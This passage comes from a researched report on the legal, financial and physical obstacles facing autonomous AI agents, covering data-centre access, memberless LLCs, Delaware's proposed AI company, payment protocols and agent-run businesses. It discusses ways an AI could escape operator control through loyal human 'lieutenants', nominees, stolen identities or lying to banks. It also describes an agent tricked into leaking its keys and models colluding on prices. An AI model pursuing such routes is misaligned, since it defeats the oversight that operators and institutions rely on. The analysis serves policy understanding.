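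### A failed part in a locked server room

Suppose a company rents a locked cabinet in someone else's data centre and has an AI agent look after the server inside. One of the server's two power supplies fails. The server keeps running on the other, so the agent has a few days to get the part replaced.

| Step | Needs a body? | Needs a key? | Needs a person the guard will admit? |
|---|---|---|---|
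| Notice the fault and identify the part | No | No | No |
| Order a replacement | No | No | No |
| Bring it to the loading bay | Yes | No | No |
| Book a visit | No | No | No, but the booking must name one |
| Pass the guard | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open the room and the cabinet | Yes | Yes | Already inside |
| Find the right server | Yes | No | Already inside |
| Swap the part | Yes | No | Already inside |
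| Check that the repair worked | No | No | No |
| Take the old part away | Yes | No | Possibly, if equipment needs a pass to leave |

The agent can do four of the ten steps remotely, using the company's accounts. Servers commonly report their own faults over the network, and many can also switch on a small light so that a person in the aisle can find the right one.

A courier can make the trip to the loading bay. To get past it, a person needs the approval of a guard, who compares their face and document with a list of names. The guard checks identity, not skill with power supplies, and so will admit a clumsy trainee who is on the list but not an expert who isn't.

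The agent would probably skip most of this. Many data centres sell a service called remote hands, where their own technicians do small jobs on customers' machines. The agent files a request, and a technician who passes the guard every morning does the swap in a few minutes. The technician doesn't need to know that the request came from an AI. Under the test from the first section, the agent has acted on its operator's authority.

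If the company has cancelled its contract, or the server never belonged to it, the agent may still have the money to hire a competent technician, but the guard would turn the technician away. The agent would need help from someone the data centre already admits. That person might help for pay, by mistake or out of loyalty, but only someone who helped out of loyalty would be a lieutenant.

A robot could do some of the physical steps today, though not reliably. Walking down the aisle looks feasible. Fitting the new part is harder to judge, because Astra's perfect record at seating a part came from a simulator, while the poor record with light bulbs came from a real robot. The data centre would also have good reason to keep such a robot out, since the next cabinet belongs to another customer and a robot that drops one part in 25 could do expensive damage.

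### Ability and permission

Better robots would remove limits of ability, such as weak grasping, slow reactions, breakdowns and confusion in new rooms. They would also remove some limits of permission, since people keep robots out partly because they are clumsy. Building owners already let in machines they trust, such as a hotel's own cleaning robot. Firms sold an estimated 199,000 service robots for transport, hospitality and cleaning in 2024.

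But that robot can enter because the hotel bought it. A stranger's robot wouldn't gain permission to enter by being more capable. According to Scientific American, robots have already learned to insert keys using cameras alone, but that skill doesn't help a robot that nobody has given a key.

Needing permission is a weaker barrier than physical impossibility. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* argues that a sufficiently smart AI could take charge of robots by hacking or by deceiving people, and that companies may put AIs in charge of whole fleets. An AI in charge of a fleet would already have the operator's permission, at least inside the operator's own buildings. Hacking looks less promising for now because only a few thousand humanoids are at work, mostly in small pilots where people would notice one wandering off. That protection will shrink if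 orders like Agility's become common.

A robot's own software may also refuse. Along with its new model, DeepMind released a set of 1,500 prompts designed to trick a robot into dangerous actions. With the language model Gemini 4 Argon supervising, the robot system resisted 98.8% of them according to UA.News, or 99.5% according to Infobae. At those rates, only about 7 to 18 prompts would succeed, but a persistent agent could keep trying. The test also covers only dangerous actions. Carrying a disk drive out of a room endangers no one nearby, and a robot might do it without any way of knowing whose drive it was.

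*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that a superintelligent AI might not need robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. A good enough robot could do the assistants' pipetting, but their access would be harder to replace because the laboratory's staff gave it to people they knew.

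## Legal identity: signatures, permits and companies

An AI agent can type a name on a contract, but the contract binds nobody unless the law treats that signature as some legal person's. The agent can't be that person. It can't own the stock it orders, and a supplier with an unpaid bill has to sue whoever put the agent to work. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software could acquire something close to a legal existence, but he accepts in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) that autonomous systems "are not legal persons under current law".

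The obstacle for AI agents is that legislatures haven't made software a legal person, not that it lacks a body or a mind. A company has neither, but it can own a factory because legislatures made companies legal persons. They did so because it was useful to keep a business's property and debts separate from its owners'.

An agent with an operator can usually manage without legal personhood. Under the 2000 US federal law on electronic signatures, a contract doesn't lose its force merely because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it is meant to bind. Luna's orders for the San Francisco shop presumably bound its operator's company in this way. An operator can also be held responsible for what its software tells customers. In 2024 Air Canada in effect argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was responsible for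 its own misleading advice about fares. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

Cases in which an agent exceeds its instructions are harder. If an employee places an order against instructions, the employer may still have to honour it if the supplier reasonably believed the employee had authority. The operator of an AI agent could likewise have to honour the agent's orders. Courts have had few chances to decide what a supplier may reasonably believe about an AI agent's authority.

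### From filing to first contract

Suppose someone wants an AI agent to run a small online stationery shop through a new limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware, the leading US state for forming companies. An LLC's owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. The main rules are in Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* and the instructions of the IRS, the federal tax agency. In the table, "registered agent" means a person or firm with a Delaware office that receives legal papers for the company, not an AI agent.

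| Step | Does the rule demand a named human? | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An organiser signs and files the certificate of formation | No, the signer can be another company | Delaware Code |
| The company appoints a registered agent | Yes, as a contact | Delaware Code |
| The company gets a tax number | Yes, the person in control | IRS |
| The company opens a bank account | Usually, someone in control | Federal rules against money laundering |
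| A signatory makes the first contract | No, but the other side may ask for one | Contract law and the law on electronic signatures |
| The company gets any licence it needs | Depends on the trade | The licensing authority |

A Delaware LLC's certificate of formation must give the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent, but it doesn't have to name an owner. The signature can be electronic, and someone signing on another's behalf doesn't have to prove their authority. But under the Delaware Code, the signature also counts as an oath, under penalty of perjury, that the facts are true as far as the signer knows, and no court can punish software for perjury. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according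 to Government Technology.

The company must give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who can receive messages. This contact may be an employee or someone the company has designated, and doesn't have to own or manage the company. If the company fails to keep a current contact on file, the registered agent may resign. The state then cancels the company if it doesn't find a new registered agent within 30 days.

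The tax number is harder to get without a human who has real power. The application must name a "responsible party", which the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* defines for most companies as the person who can control, manage or direct the company and its money. An individual with authority to bind the company must also sign the form. Until 2019, companies could name another company as the responsible party. The National Law Review explains that it must now be a natural person, unless the applicant is a government body, and that this person must give a Social Security or individual taxpayer number if eligible for one.

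The stationery shop can easily name the person who controls it. The founder can overrule the agent or switch it off, so the founder is in control even if the agent makes every daily decision. A company controlled only by its software could not truthfully name anyone.

Without a tax number, the company can't open a bank account or start a payroll, as the law firm Nossaman's *EIN Kleine Komplikation* points out. Once it has one, the bank runs its own identity check and generally asks which human is in charge.

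After that, the law mostly stops requiring a human. No general rule requires a person to approve an order for 500 notebooks. The agent can accept a wholesaler's terms online, and the company becomes the buyer. A landlord or a large supplier may still insist on a named officer, but out of caution rather than legal obligation.

Rules on who can hold a licence vary more. A company can generally hold a shop's licence, while professional licences belong to individuals. Since April 2026, Delaware has expressly barred nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding licences as nurses or physicians, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The online form an authority chooses can matter as much as the rule, as BankID did for the Stockholm café.

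A single founder could be the named person wherever the shop needs one. Most of the founder's work is done once the company exists, but the founder must remain reachable and be the person in control.

### Why the forms ask for a person

Some identity rules for companies exist partly to prevent crime. Delaware requires registered agents to follow state regulations on verifying the identity of their contacts, with the stated purpose of reducing the risk of unlawful business. The IRS bars companies from naming a nominee as the responsible party because nominees hide who owns a company and have helped owners avoid tax, according to Mondaq's *The Responsible Party Changes Effective May 2019*.

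The IRS also wants a person it can contact about each company. Nossaman describes the agency's worry about "zombie entities", companies with no live person who can answer for them. A company has 60 days to report a change of responsible party, so a founder who leaves is supposed to name a successor.

Someone suing the company may not need the contact person, because they can serve the papers on Delaware's Secretary of State if nobody can find the registered agent. But winning a case against a company with no assets is worth little, and a court can't imprison a company. A named human has something to lose, which gives them a reason to ask what the company is doing.

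Fraud against these identity checks is hard to measure separately. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related crime in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million (Buczek 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). Those figures cover every kind of AI-related crime, so they give at best a loose upper bound on reported losses from using AI to defeat identity checks. Unreported losses could also be large.

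### Bayern's company without members

Bayern's idea is that software could take over an existing legal person instead of becoming one. Bitcoin let a program hold and spend money without a bank or a human owner, and Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that an LLC with no members would be a useful legal form for such a program.

The technique he later set out has four steps. A human founder forms an LLC in the ordinary way. The founder then adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal contract, that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder transfers the program and the hardware it runs on to the company. Finally, the founder, who is the only member, resigns.

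If the company survives that last step, no human owns it, and the operating agreement still ties its actions to the program. Bayern argues that an agreement can work like an algorithm. If a contract can validly require the company to sell when a price passes $10, it can also require the company to sell when a program outputs "sell". The software would still own nothing, but the company it directed could own property, make contracts and go to court. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, calls this "basic legal personhood or at least a very close surrogate of it".

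Delaware looks like a poor place to run an LLC with no members. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC has one or more members by definition and dissolves when it has none, unless a new member joins within 90 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement allows. The agreement might set that period at 500 years, but the exception would still depend on somebody eventually joining, with effect from the date the last member left. It therefore seems meant to cover a gap after a member's death rather than to let an LLC go without members forever.

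Other states have looser laws. Scholars writing in Technical.ly agree with Bayern that some states allow an LLC with no human owner, for example when all the partners have died, though they doubt that legislators had AI in mind. Häusermann examined the argument from a Swiss law perspective in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, and described what Bayern offers as de facto personhood in certain US states. Other critics worried more about the result than about how Bayern read the statutes. One warned that human survival might depend on rejecting his premises.

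Bayern answers the doubters partly on practical grounds. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says such structures "already work today", though he concedes that everything in law is open to dispute. He also thinks regulators would struggle to prevent them because there are many jurisdictions and many ways to achieve the same result.

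No court or registry appears to have ruled that a company run by software can exist permanently without members. Delaware's certificate of formation doesn't name a company's members, so the state could keep such a company on its register for years without noticing that it had none or deciding whether that was allowed. The company's legal status would be tested when somebody sued it or challenged its right to sue.

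Even after a win in court, the tax form would still be a problem. The founder could truthfully be listed as the responsible party on the day of the application but not after resigning, and the company would have no successor to report. It would have the same problem if a bank asked who controlled it. Bayern's company might therefore exist in law but be unable to do much ordinary business, unless it could manage without a bank.

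### Delaware's AI company keeps one human owner

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would openly manage. The AIC could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

The draft would rule out Bayern's final step. An AIC must have exactly one member, either an individual or a Delaware business, and it dissolves if it has none. One AIC can't be the member of another, which prevents a chain made up entirely of AICs. Each AIC must also have a "member representative" who is a living human being. If the AI manager disappears, the member has 30 days to choose a replacement and must run the company until the replacement is in place.

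Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". Nay is chief executive of Norm Ai, which is leading the work on the AIC framework with the state. The June draft is stricter than their description, since only the member could start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. An AI manager whose customer refused to pay would have to ask its human owner to go to court.

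In return, the member is protected from the company's debts. The member loses this protection by leaving the company short of capital, using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The first AICs would operate only in a 30-month trial, and a committee of officials, lawyers and technologists would decide which to admit. These AICs could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut the AI agent down.

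Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce is coming anyway, and that without a legal form it will move offshore, beyond the reach of courts. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. The stationery shop supports his view, because it shows that an ordinary LLC already lets an agent trade, provided a human remains in control.

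The more serious disagreement is about who pays for harm. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield". Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains how that could happen in a paper abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide one risky business among many of them, each with little money to lose. Many would also run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once.

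Delaware's trial would contain the first problem for a while, because each new use of AI needs its own application and the state sets a capital minimum. Those safeguards would weaken if a permanent law let anyone form an AIC by filing a certificate.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose companies run only by machines because they see them as a step towards AI rights that would disempower people. They want the law to require human control of AI systems. The Delaware draft partly does this, but a human who owns a company and lets software make every decision has rather little control.

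No AIC exists yet. The proposal awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, according to Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026). It needs a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it imposes a tax. In October James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House oversight committee, demanded the state's documents on the plan, citing fears that it could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility. Governor Matt Meyer replied that he would wait for "the political winds" to die down after the election, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

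### The states that have banned AI personhood

Other states have instead banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee seems to be the fourth. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed a ban in April 2026. A wiki is weak evidence, and The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but in November Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four states with bans, which fits the wiki's account.

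Several other legislatures took up bans in 2026. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2, according to LexBlog, but that alone didn't make it law. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. It was pending in June, as were bills in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Ohio's will lapse if it doesn't pass before the 2025–2026 session ends. The Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

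Much of the motive for banning AI personhood is liability rather than philosophy. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes the Ohio bill as an attempt to stop people from blaming the AI for what they did with it. A Kentucky lawmaker plans a 2027 bill that would apply the same idea to criminal cases.

These bans would hardly affect Luna or Mona, because an agent that acts on a company's authority relies on the company's personhood, which the bans don't change. Missouri's bill would go further. It would stop an AI from owning property or serving as a company's manager or director, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). A Senate committee heard the bill in March. Even if it passed, a company could appoint a human manager who always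 took the AI's advice.

If Delaware passes its bill, a court in Utah or Idaho may have to decide whether a Delaware AIC operating in that state is an AI or a company. The draft bill supports treating it as a company, since the AI is only the manager and the company has a separate owner.

### Representatives, nominees and victims

An identity check can confirm that a person exists and matches a document, but it is much less useful for finding out why that person's name is on the form.

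The name may belong to a knowing representative, such as the founder of the stationery shop, who understands that an AI runs the business and agrees to answer for it. Pay or a share of the profits is usually enough reason to agree, and some firms serve as registered agents for hundreds of companies they know little about. Under the Delaware draft, the member would owe the AI-run company "fiduciary duties of loyalty and care". This loyalty is a legal duty that ordinary company directors also owe, often in return for a fee. It requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own in company business, and they can resign.

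A representative needs loyalty that goes beyond the job when the risk exceeds the reward. Someone who signs false statements for an AI, or keeps its company open after the operator has tried to close it, risks a perjury charge for a business that may not be able to protect them. A hired professional would probably resign, so the AI would need a lieutenant who stays out of devotion.

A nominee, in the sense used here, lends a name without understanding what it is for. The IRS uses the word more broadly. In its *Correcting Business Information Where a Nominee Was Used*, a nominee is someone with limited authority to act for a company, usually for a short time while it is being set up, and may fully understand the arrangement. A nominee who doesn't understand it needs no loyalty to an AI, may not know that one is involved, and might agree for a small fee or as a favour to a friend.

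Problems can come later, when a bank calls with questions the nominee can't answer, or the nominee gets nervous and tells someone about the arrangement. Affection may matter more for keeping a nominee than for finding one. Peoples Temple chose its last account holder with that in mind. A devoted chatbot user might serve as a nominee or a representative, depending on how much they understood.

An AI that used a stolen identity would be acting without a human lieutenant, because the victim gives it neither loyalty nor consent. It would have no one to send if a bank asked to see the account holder in person, and the victim could learn of the fraud from a letter and expose it at any time.

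## Money: earning it, holding it and spending it

An agent might want a stolen or borrowed name partly because banks ask for one. It can send payments from its operator's account if the operator allows it, but the money belongs to the operator. Besides holding money, an agent has to spend it sensibly and, if nobody keeps topping up the account, earn more.

### Holding money without a bank

Nobody has to give a name to open a cryptocurrency wallet. A wallet is essentially a secret key, a long number that lets anyone who knows it sign transfers from a matching public address. The network checks only the signature. *A402* (2026) says that blockchains tie assets to cryptographic keys and separate ownership from physical identity. Any agent that can run code can generate a key in less than a second.

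Companies have let software pay their bills for decades, so the crypto research firm Four Pillars goes too far when it calls the existing financial system "structurally incompatible" with an economy of agents. The firm's argument is partly that banks' identity checks require a human face. Its claim is closer to the truth for an agent with no company behind it.

A key gives the agent control of the money but not legal ownership, and if someone stole the coins, no bank could reverse the transfer.

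Most cryptocurrencies swing in price, so agents mainly use stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a handful of regulated companies issue most stablecoins. One of them, Circle, can freeze its USDC tokens at a particular address. An agent that holds its own key avoids a bank's identity check, but the issuer can still stop it from spending its stablecoins.

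### Who held Truth Terminal's fortune

The best-known case of an AI with a fortune is Truth Terminal, an account on the social network X that Andy Ayrey started as an art project. Ayrey gave a language model limited freedom to post. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, crypto traders responded to its posts by creating and promoting a token called GOAT. The price rose sharply, and the tokens allocated to the bot were soon worth more than a million dollars.

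Other people also sent it tokens, hoping for exposure. CryptoRank later valued its holdings at $43 million, spread over more than 500 meme tokens (cryptocurrencies based on jokes). Much of that was paper wealth, because selling a large amount of a small token makes its price collapse.

Truth Terminal didn't control the wallet. In a post reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said that he managed it and would transfer it to a legal entity "(trust or similar)" designed to meet the bot's needs. He promised not to touch its holdings until there was a transparent way to govern them. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, an unsigned article and a weaker source, describes a separate wallet for a $50,000 bitcoin grant from the investor Marc Andreessen. Withdrawals from it needed approval from both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council". The two arrangements could both have existed,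 and people controlled the funds in each.

By early 2025 Ayrey had decided to set up a foundation, according to CryptoRank, but this does not show that the foundation had already taken over the assets. Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey also sold the bot's holdings of one token, Fartcoin, in a private sale on condition that the buyers hold them responsibly.

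Ayrey fits the definition of an operator better than that of a lieutenant. He knowingly looked after the AI's assets for a long time and spoke of its needs, as a lieutenant would, but he was also its creator, and the decisions about the money appear to have been his. A keeper who moved money against their own judgement because the AI had asked would be much closer to one of Jim Jones's financial secretaries.

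Ayrey could technically have given the bot the key, but that would have been risky because so many strangers talked to it all day.

### Giving an agent permission to pay

Card networks and technology firms have designed several schemes for AI agents to spend someone else's money. Each scheme needs another way to show that a human wanted the purchase, which clicking "buy" used to do.

AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in 2025, does this with mandates, which are digitally signed records that nobody can alter unnoticed. One kind of mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. The other covers the money and goes to the firms that process the payment. Each has an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which fixes a particular purchase. Suppose someone wants an agent to buy a coffee before work:

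| | Open mandate | Closed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | One flat white from a nearby café | One large flat white from the café on the corner |
| Payment | Up to $6 on this card | $4.50 on this card, for that order |

The person can either approve the final order or set the open mandates and leave. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* calls the second arrangement "Human Not Present" and gives the example of an agent buying scarce tickets the moment they go on sale. If the person disputes the charge, the records should show whether the agent stayed within its limits.

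Mastercard and Google developed a compatible system, Verifiable Intent. It links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase in one record (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, the cardholder has to complete a biometric step, such as a fingerprint or face scan, before the agent can buy.

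Businesses can use Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard (2026) launched in June. A company gives its agent a credential and a spending limit, which the payment system enforces. The system works with cards, bank accounts and stablecoins. Mastercard also handles the customer identity checks, according to Nilson Report's *Mastercard’s Agent Pay for Machine-to-Machine Payments*, so an agent can't avoid them in this system by using stablecoins.

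These schemes have the human approve spending in advance. One fingerprint might cover a month of groceries, which the agent can then buy without further approval. By the first section's test, the agent is spending on its operator's authority, and giving that authority takes no more loyalty than setting up a direct debit.

AI agents have spent little money so far. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase of one cup of coffee. In a pilot with Visa, agents paid approved business invoices from start to finish through suppliers' websites, according to The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance*. Mastercard's chief executive told investors that the numbers were not yet significant overall but were rising every week (The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*).

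Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many shoppers are wary of giving a bot the final say. They have some reason to be, because the basic question of who pays when an authorised agent makes the wrong transaction is still open, according to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce*.

### What an agent can buy with its own wallet

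An agent can pay without a card by using x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. A program sends a request to a website, which returns a price. The program repeats the request with a signed stablecoin payment attached. A go-between called a facilitator then puts the transfer on the blockchain and covers the network fee.

This makes tiny purchases practical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment firm Stripe's standard US card rate as 2.9% plus 30 cents. Firecrawl, which extracts text from web pages, sells queries for a cent each, so the card fee would be about thirty times the price. The investment firm a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* lists browser sessions and image generation among the other things on sale. Most of the activity it found was in developer tools, and an agent can use nearly all of these without a delivery address.

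Published totals for x402 range from tens of millions of dollars in a year to billions in a month. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives the largest, for August 2026, but 88% of that money went through a single contract for moving funds between blockchains. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted $52.7 million in payments through known facilitators since May 2025. After Hodge removed suspicious flows, including wallets' payments to themselves, $25.6 million remained. Roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million of that (0.6% to 7.5%) looked like the work of AI agents.

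The low estimate may be too low, because Hodge's test treats an agent that keeps paying one fixed price as an ordinary script. Still, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found similar reasons for doubt on Base, the blockchain it studied most closely. Of $44.1 million in x402 payments over 280 days, only $187,861 could be traced to a named service, and at most $20.3 million was independent trade. Facilitators cover the fees, so anyone can inflate their activity by paying themselves repeatedly at almost no cost.

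Agents can already make payments without a person approving each one, but there is little evidence yet of them using this ability to buy things they need.

### Fifty paperclips

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an AI agent a real payment card. The agent picked the name Cassandra, and they called it Cass. They also gave it email and social media accounts and about two weeks to show what it could do, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026).

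Fry and Maginnis asked the AI agent Cass to buy 50 paperclips. It found a bargain, but the shop's checks against bots stopped the purchase, and by then Cass had run up more than $100 in AI usage fees. tapen explains in *A Postscript about Claude Mythos* that the bill was so high because the agent sent its entire chat history back to the model with every decision. That design fault is fairly easy to fix, but the checks against bots are harder for an agent to deal with because shops put them there on purpose. A person with the same card could have finished the order in a minute or two.

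Cass was worse at keeping secrets. Its makers added George, supposedly a software engineer but really Fry on another phone, to their group chat and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. Cass gave him its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website.

A bank can cancel a card after a leak like that. If Cass had kept its savings in a cryptocurrency wallet, anyone who saw the key could have emptied it permanently, so an agent that can't keep a secret can't safely hold money in one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls it unacceptable to let an agent use an unconstrained company card or private key, and Cass's case supports that view.

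Better models handle money more carefully. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models real stablecoins and 80 small payment tasks, with simulated sellers who sometimes tried to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. But when a seller asked an agent to pay again for something it had already bought, the 12 models together paid in 52 of 108 cases.

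In one task, a seller asked for another tenth of a cent for a company filing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid and was cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the test by refusing, though it spent more than Sonnet because it bought the filing elsewhere for a cent. A tenth of a cent matters little, but an operator with a $10,000 invoice would want the agent that checks its receipts. The benchmark's budgets were a few cents, so it can't show how the same models would behave with larger sums, or with a fraudster who had weeks to work on them.

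Running the agents often cost much more than what they bought. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to research financial questions, it spent an average of less than one cent per question on data and $2.20 on computation. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model unrelated to the shop's agent, cost under three cents per question in total, but it passed only two of the 26 payment tasks that tested resistance to dishonest sellers. An agent that lived on its own earnings would have a reason to use the cheap model, even though that model is the most likely to lose the money.

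### What agents have earned

Real businesses run by agents have mostly lost money or made very little. The agent Cass designed a mug with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online shop without being shown how. Its makers threatened to switch it off unless it sold a mug by nine the next morning. It emailed a newspaper's technology editor and pitched the mugs to the Science Museum in London, but made no money. The San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café had far more time and money, but neither has shown a profit.

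An earlier shop did no better. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small office shop. Claudius sold goods at a loss and turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. That model is now old, and current models would probably accept the offer.

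Agents have done better at trading when buyers and sellers were already willing. In Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude bargain over the belongings of 69 employees, who each had a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to The Logical Indian, or a little over $20 each. People represented by weaker models got worse results and didn't notice. But the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and the agents were trading goods that people already owned, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether an agent could earn a living from strangers.

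Online services might suit an agent better, since they don't need a physical shop. According to Bitquery, 54,383 addresses received an x402-type payment on Base in August 2026, and the median address took $2.50 that month. Some of those sellers are surely people. An AI agent with that income, paying its own bills at Claude Fable 5.2's average rate, could afford to research one question a month. The same data includes steadier businesses, with nearly all of the 95 sellers that took at least 1,000 payments in July still trading in August. It is not known whether an AI runs any of them.

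Truth Terminal remains the exception, and it didn't sell anything. Its money came from attention, gifts and a speculative boom, which another agent couldn't count on repeating. It is also the case that most resembles a charismatic leader's, because strangers sent money to a personality. But they didn't have to be devoted to it, and many presumably hoped their own tokens would rise in value.

Simulated businesses seem to do much better. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest in which three models ran rival vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That balance includes its starting money, so its profit was lower. The models also tried to fix prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed.

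The simulations have become more realistic. Epoch AI notes that Vending-Bench 2, a related test in which an agent runs its own business for a simulated year, includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. But a simulated agent never has to persuade a landlord, get past a shop's checks against bots or find someone to fill the machine. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes real vending machines that people from the company restocked, for a fee, when an agent asked. The simulated profits are decent evidence that models can set prices and manage stock, but poor evidence that an agent could support itself.

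### Paperclips, payroll and a call from the bank

Whether an agent needs a human to make a payment depends more on who receives the money than on the amount. An agent with a funded wallet can already make online purchases of a few cents or a few dollars alone, as long as the seller takes stablecoins. Somebody has to put the first money in, but that can be a customer or a stranger. To buy ordinary goods, the agent usually needs a card, and therefore an operator who has agreed to a spending limit but doesn't have to approve each purchase.

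Payroll and rent require a human sooner, even when the amounts are modest. An agent could easily send a landlord $7,500 in stablecoins, but a legal person has to hold the lease and employ the staff. Once a human has set up a company to do this, the agent could make the monthly payments itself, much as agents paid approved invoices in Visa's pilot.

A bank may hold a large or unusual transfer and call the customer to ask what it is for. An agent can prepare the paperwork, but the bank will generally want to hear from someone it has identified. An honest company can leave this to its finance director, who doesn't need to be loyal to the AI. If the true answer would stop the transfer, the agent needs somebody willing to lie to the bank, and pay alone may not persuade them to take that risk.

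Blockchains don't have this checkpoint. Bitquery found a single $10 million payment among the August transfers between chains. But a landlord or a payroll company will usually want ordinary money. A regulated exchange that converts stablecoins into a bank deposit has to verify its customers' identities, so an agent with plenty of money in its own wallet could still need to use somebody's name to pay rent.

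## The trust of institutions

A legal name and plenty of money don't always persuade a seller, as Aum found when it tried to buy a laser measuring system.

Institutions tend to worry about whether a stranger will pay and what it will do with what it gets. An AI agent can often settle the first worry by paying in advance. A wholesaler that already has the money for 20 kg of coffee has little reason to ask who runs the café. Prepayment doesn't settle the second worry, and it doesn't help an agent get things an institution doesn't sell, such as a permit or the right to change its software.

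In those cases an institution usually looks for some mix of four things. It may want credentials from a recognised body, such as a licence, a degree or a verified account, or a record of past dealings that others can check. Many institutions also want a person they can hold to account, who would lose money, a job or their liberty if something went wrong. Bankers and officials often rely on having met someone in person.

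| Part of trust | Can an AI earn it openly? | Can it counterfeit it? | Can it borrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Only if the issuer accepts software | Yes, until somebody checks with the issuer | Yes, from a licensed operator or employee |
| Track record | Yes, with time | A thin one, quickly | Yes, from the operator's company |
| A person to hold to account | No | Until somebody needs to find that person | Yes, usually from the operator |
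| Acquaintance in person | No, though calls and messages partly replace it | Briefly, on a screen | Yes, from a colleague the institution knows |

The track record is the most promising of these for an honest agent. If Mona paid every wholesaler on time for a year, they would have good reason to deliver on credit. But a record helps predict only how the same party will behave, and an operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight. A supplier that learned to trust Luna might be dealing with a different Claude model a few months later, under the same name and email address. The operator's own record is probably a better guide.

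An agent with its own money could leave a deposit, which would partly make up for the lack of a person to hold to account. The deposit would cover a broken window or an unpaid invoice, but it can't replace the threat of prison.

### Invented developers

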